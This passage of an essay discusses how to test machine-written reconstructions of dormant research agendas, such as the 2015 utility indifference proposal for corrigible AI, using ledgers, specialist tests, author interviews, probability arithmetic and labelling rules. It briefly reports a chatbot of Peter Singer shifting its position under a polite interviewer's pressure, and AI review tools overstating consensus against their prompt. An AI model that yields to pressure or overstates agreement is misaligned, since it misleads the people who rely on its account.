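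To make the test more useful for an agenda, the student can rewrite the genuine and machine answers in the same plain style, then check that their claims haven't changed. The specialists mark any sentence the authors would not have written and give a reason, which the student can check against the texts. This can reveal a wrong emphasis, or an argument nobody in the group would have made, even when a passage supports each separate claim. The test misses any misreading the specialists share, and they may well share one if they learned the agenda from the same later summary.

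A dormant agenda may have only one specialist left, so it helps to offer five answers per question, which gives a guess only a one in five chance of being right. Someone guessing would find the genuine answer to at least 5 of 10 questions with a probability of about 0.033. With two answers per question, they would get 5 of 10 right on average.

### Asking the original authors

Only the authors can supply a reason that nobody wrote down. They are busy, so the student should send them a short list taken from the ledger's "inferred" and "unknown" rows rather than the whole reconstruction.

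It is better to ask an open question before mentioning the model's explanation. Suppose the student finds someone who helped write the 2013 planning note and asks, "Did you prefer a good-enough plan because exploits produce extreme scores?" The author may well say yes, because it is a good reason and more than ten years have passed, and would then have endorsed a confabulation. If the student first asks why a good-enough plan seemed safer, the author may give a different reason or admit to having forgotten. If there are several authors, it is better to ask each one separately before they compare memories.

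People are not perfectly consistent even over short periods. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes survey data from 2,058 Americans on which models predicted individuals' answers with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after dividing by how consistently people repeated their own answers. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers roughly 82% of the time. Survey answers differ from research positions, but it is still unreasonable to expect an author to reproduce every detail of a paper from 2015. Asking an author a few of the same questions again some weeks later gives a rough idea of how reliable the other answers are.

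Authors also change their minds. *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (Häyry, 2025) describes an interview with a chatbot that represents the philosopher Peter Singer, about whether scientists should stop using a tiny roundworm in research if it might be sentient. The chatbot first said that the benefits of research outweigh the negligible harm, but its answers gradually became more favorable to precaution after Häyry raised the idea. Singer objected that the chatbot had been too lenient, and asked how science could progress without trade-offs.

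Häyry then wonders whether the chatbot might be right about where Singer's published work points. Singer is also interpreting things he wrote years ago, so he may not have the last word that philosophers are usually assumed to have. The people who maintain the chatbot could then keep editing it to match his latest convictions or hold him to his published record. The chatbot may equally have given way because a polite interviewer pressed it, in which case its concession would not be evidence about Singer's work.

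The best evidence for testing a reconstruction depends on the claim. A 2015 paper is better evidence of what it says than anyone's memory of it. But if no text explains why the authors dropped an approach, their testimony may be the only evidence, and it should still be recorded with the date they gave it.

Improvements to an old argument are harder to spot than changes of mind. According to *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Dennett later wished he had added a sentence to his answer about robots. Researchers who have spent ten years thinking about a problem will naturally explain their old argument in its best form, often without noticing that they have improved it. Even authors who judge arguments strictly, like those who rejected both of the agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, can do this. An author may then object to a faithful account because it includes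 a mistake they would no longer make.

An author's rejection of a claim is usually more informative than an author's approval, provided the student asks for the reason. The reason matters because "We never assumed that" points to a possible error, which the student can check in the text, while "That isn't how I would put it now" doesn't. Skinner's maxim rules out descriptions that the authors could never have accepted, but a description they like today may still misstate what they once thought.

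When an author's answer differs from the text, the ledger should have a separate, dated row for each. For Dennett's robots, one row would give the view he defended in the 1970s and 1980s, and another would give his answer in the experiment.

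## Deciding whether an agenda has been recovered

Once a reconstruction has passed a few tests, someone will want to say that the agenda has been recovered. "Recovered" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Someone has summarised the texts. | A list of the texts, a record of where the student searched for others, and a passage for every claim |
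| Someone has reconstructed the reasoning. | Passages for the authors' reasons and for the alternatives they rejected, correct answers to contrast questions, and gaps left as gaps |
| People can use the agenda on new problems. | Newcomers who learned it from the reconstruction handle a case the authors never discussed, without a model's help, and someone who knows the original texts judges the result |
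| The programme is active again. | Several people publish work on the original problem over some years and criticise one another's results |

"Recovered" should mean that people can do the agenda's work again. Even a faithful account of its reasoning isn't enough, and neither is activity under its old name, because the group may be working on a different problem.

The ledger supports a summary of the 2015 version of utility indifference and most of the reasoning behind it, but not an explanation of why work on the formula stopped. Koen Holtman and Elliott Thornley built on the paper's requirements and theorems, so those are evidently usable. Hardly anyone seems to work on the formula itself. That may be the right outcome given the theorem about successors, and it should not count as a failure of the reconstruction.

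### Accurate summaries with little reasoning in them

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested how well AI tools move from summarising a literature to reasoning about it. They used a small, closed set of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM each received all the articles and wrote a synthesis organised around ten themes. Two experts then rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which.

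One expert gave the three syntheses average scores of 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The other, who had led the human-written review of the same articles, was more generous, giving Claude's synthesis 4.2 for insight, but noticed that none of the tools had identified Spain as lying on the air's path from Africa, a point central to the dispute over where the plume originates. Although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", and all three tools overstated the agreement in the literature.

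The researchers partly blame their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but never rewarded justified interpretations. A source ledger can discourage a model from interpreting in a similar way. A student who asks only for claims supported by passages may get a good summary but a poor reconstruction. It therefore makes sense to ask for the reasoning separately and record it as inferred until a supporting passage is found.

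Even claiming to have summarised the texts requires finding them first. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had tools search for the 102 articles, Codex found 42 and Claude Code found 15. With a university library login, the tools found 82 and 79, respectively. A dormant agenda has no list to check against, so the student should record which archives they searched and which ones blocked them.

### Why a fluent account is convincing

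*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the correct answer the higher estimate about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information that their explanations failed to convey.

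A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants ranked the correct answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, which is no real difference.

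The participants were members of the public, the questions were mostly outside their expertise, and the models are now old, but a newcomer to a dormant agenda is in a similar position. Expressions of doubt lowered participants' confidence, and their judgments improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This suggests that a reconstruction should state each doubt in the sentence it applies to, because few readers will look it up in the ledger.

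In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, an opinion article that draws on earlier experiments, Messeri and Crockett (2024) place such results in a wider argument. People tend to think they understand things more deeply than they do, and this "illusion of explanatory depth" is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures. In one experiment they cite, people reported understanding a phenomenon better after merely learning that scientists understood it. In another, students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. This is why newcomers should stop using the model before trying a new case. A student who has just read why the 2015 agent neglects its successors may feel able to derive the result, and can check by spending ten minutes trying to derive it on a blank sheet of paper.

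Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, and they may believe that a tool has no standpoint. By analogy, a student could mistake the texts a search tool can find for the whole agenda, or treat the model's version of the agenda as neutral when it reflects what researchers in the field now find interesting. Messeri and Crockett argue that better models won't remove these illusions, because the illusions concern what people believe about their own understanding.

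Newer experiments with specialist readers have had mixed results. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 33 people with machine-learning expertise whether abstracts were human-written, machine-written or machine-edited. They were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as if they had guessed, and reported moderate confidence. They identified only three of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts. One reader attributed an abstract written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". But the readers were judging authorship, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed an abstract that misstated its paper.

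*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors who edited abstracts were more confident in their edits when AI had written the draft. How readable they found the text explained most of the difference.

On the other side, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had 30 people use an academic search engine with and without a machine-written summary of the top results. Confidence in their decisions was slightly but not significantly higher with the summaries. The sample was too small to rule out an effect, and participants rarely expanded the summaries. Researchers interviewed for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), including frequent users, said they don't trust models to write literature reviews on their own. They also struggled to control small shifts in meaning or attribution when AI rewrote a text. General distrust is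 healthy, but it doesn't help a reader identify which sentence is wrong. None of these experiments gave researchers a faithful and an unfaithful account of the same work and compared their confidence in each.

### What a passed test is worth

Since confidence is a poor guide, the student has to rely on test results, and those are easy to overrate too. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reconstructions are faithful, and that a test passes 90% of faithful ones and 30% of unfaithful ones. Then 18 faithful and 24 unfaithful accounts pass, so

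$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 43\%.$$

An account that has passed a fairly good test is still more likely to be unfaithful than faithful. If it passes a second, independent test with the same pass rates, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^2}{0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.162}{0.234} \approx 69\%.$$

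Each test an account passes triples the odds that it is faithful, and it takes four passes to raise the probability above 95%. A failure is much more informative, because only 2 of the 58 accounts that fail the first test are faithful, or about 3%. All these numbers are made up. A student can roughly estimate the share of unfaithful accounts that pass a test (30% here) by planting errors, but the share of accounts that are faithful (20% here) is a guess, because nobody knows it for real reconstructions.

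The 69% figure also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an unfaithful account that passed the first test is no more likely than any other unfaithful account to pass the second. That assumption fails if the same model wrote the answer key for the contrast questions and then judged whether the passages support the claims. A model that reads "indifference" in its everyday sense will accept that reading in both tests. Suppose that unfaithful accounts that passed the first test pass the second 80% of the time. Of the 42 accounts that passed the first test, an average of 16.2 faithful and 19.2 unfaithful ones would then pass the second. The probability that an account passing both tests is faithful would be 46%, so the second test would have added almost nothing.

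Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models that judge other models' answers make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the judges carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

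independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, so the figures don't carry over directly to tests of faithfulness. The formula also describes how precisely the judges' average error rate is known, and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

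*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models it tested both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the marking model had made some of the same mistakes. A student who uses a strong model to mark a weaker model's reconstruction of an agenda should expect it to overstate the reconstruction's accuracy for the same reason.

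A second test is better if a different person runs it using a different method. One reader could trace claims to passages while another, who hasn't seen the first reader's notes, writes and marks the contrast questions. However many of these tests an account passes, they measure only its faithfulness, not whether anyone can use the agenda.

### What a false claim of recovery costs

If people believe that a good account of an agenda already exists, they have less reason to look for the authors. No study cited here has observed this effect, but it seems a serious worry for dormant agendas, because authors forget, lose old drafts and eventually die, while their papers can still be read later. The opposite could also happen, since a public account with mistakes may provoke a former researcher into correcting them.

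Funders might count an agenda as preserved and decline to pay for interviews or archiving, though this too is only an argument. A funder who reads that a model has "recovered" ten agendas for the price of a subscription is unlikely to ask which of the four claims is meant.

The third harm is that machine-written errors enter later sources, and there is evidence of this for references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It counted references whose titles matched no known work and estimated the number invented from the increase over the rate before language models were widely used. Its estimate for 2025 is 146,932, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. It also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented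 references remained despite editing and peer review.

Real researchers named in invented references had, on average, 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Nobody has measured whether accounts of agendas have the same bias, but if they do, little-known researchers who developed a dormant agenda will lose credit to famous ones.

Once an error is in the literature, a model can repeat it. One of the syntheses that Al Kalbani and colleagues collected described the Spanish plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do. The original 1968 definition was warm, dry air above a moist layer. People introduced that error, but a student who asks a model about utility indifference in 2030 may get an answer based partly on model reconstructions from 2026.

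### When an unfaithful account may be good enough

One could object that fidelity matters much less than all this checking implies. Suppose a model fills the gap in the imaginary 2013 planning note with the argument that exploits produce extreme scores. A researcher could start testing that argument immediately, and it wouldn't matter that the authors hadn't thought of it. For most dormant agendas, the alternative to a flawed account is no account, because nobody will pay a specialist to spend two months on a dozen forgotten papers. A flawed account can also help an agenda get attention, as Dummett's one-sided book helped Frege's reputation.

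I think most of this is right — for new research.

An idea for a new project has to be sound, and its origin affects only who gets the credit. The researcher should present the extreme-scores argument as new and drop any claim to have recovered the 2013 agenda.

The objection fails for a historical record, where it is an error to credit the authors with a better argument they never made. Writing "unknown" is also more useful than a good guess, because a later historian will then know what to look for.

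Revival falls in between. Someone who wants to resume the work can tolerate a wrong date or a clumsy explanation, but could lose a lot of time to a missing obstacle. If an account saves ten readers a week each but leads one of them to spend a year on an approach already refuted in the original papers, it wastes about five times as much time as it saves. A flawed account is probably still better than none if it leads readers to those papers. Otherwise it may be worse, because readers may think they know the agenda when they don't. A list of texts with the main passages marked may serve them better than a polished essay, because nobody would mistake the list for the agenda.

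### Labels and approval

In 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on machine-written text. "LLM output" now includes text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors have to put it in a visually distinct block whose header names the model. Light editing by a model is exempt, as are code and text that a person wrote after using a model for research. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector for machine-written text, and this now applies to established users as well as new ones.

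The site has this rule because readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author should be able to explain, rather than reply that they didn't write the sentence. Some established users objected that the rule treats careful work with a model the same as careless work. In the comments, one of the people who run the site offered to let authors skip the blocks if they ask before publication and vouch for everything in the text.

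Under these rules, a student who writes an account from the ledger in their own words needs no block, even if a model helped find the passages, but a student who tidies up a model's draft does need one. The label covers only who wrote the text. A student can sincerely endorse every sentence and still misstate what Soares and colleagues meant.

Merely labeling a text as machine-written may not make readers more careful, either. In a small-sample experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, average trust in fully machine-written abstracts, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.51 when readers had to guess the source and 0.54 when they knew it. Trust in human-written abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.78.

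Approval rules can supplement a label. LessWrong's 2024 glossary had authors who could approve its entries, but a dormant agenda may have none, so the approval required should depend on the claim. A second person should check a sample of the ledger for a summary. A claim to have reconstructed the reasoning also needs contrast questions from someone other than the drafter and, if a former author can be reached, that author's comments on the inferred rows. A lack of reply doesn't count as approval. Only people who have used the agenda on a new problem should announce that others can use it, and they should link to that work.

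A short statement can then accompany the reconstruction. In this example, the details of the checking are invented:

> This account covers utility indifference as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues presented it in *Corrigibility* (2015). It does not cover Armstrong's 2010 proposal or the 2017 and 2020 versions. A language model drafted it from the complete paper in October 2026, and a student revised it. The student checked all 64 claims against the paper and found that 51 are stated there, 9 are our inferences and 4 are new. A second person wrote 20 contrast questions, and a reader who had only this account answered 17 correctly. Two of the three mistakes concerned successors. None of the original authors has commented, and we found no text that explains why work on the formula stopped. We claim to have reconstructed the paper's reasoning, but not that anyone can yet use it on new problems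 or that the programme is active. Anyone citing the authors' views should cite their paper, not this account. The ledger is attached, and we will date and list any corrections.

The statement should include the model's name and version too, so that later testers can use a different one. People will copy paragraphs without the statement, so the student should also mark each inference where it occurs, for example by writing, "The paper gives no reason for this; one possibility is that exploits are rare among the first few plans."
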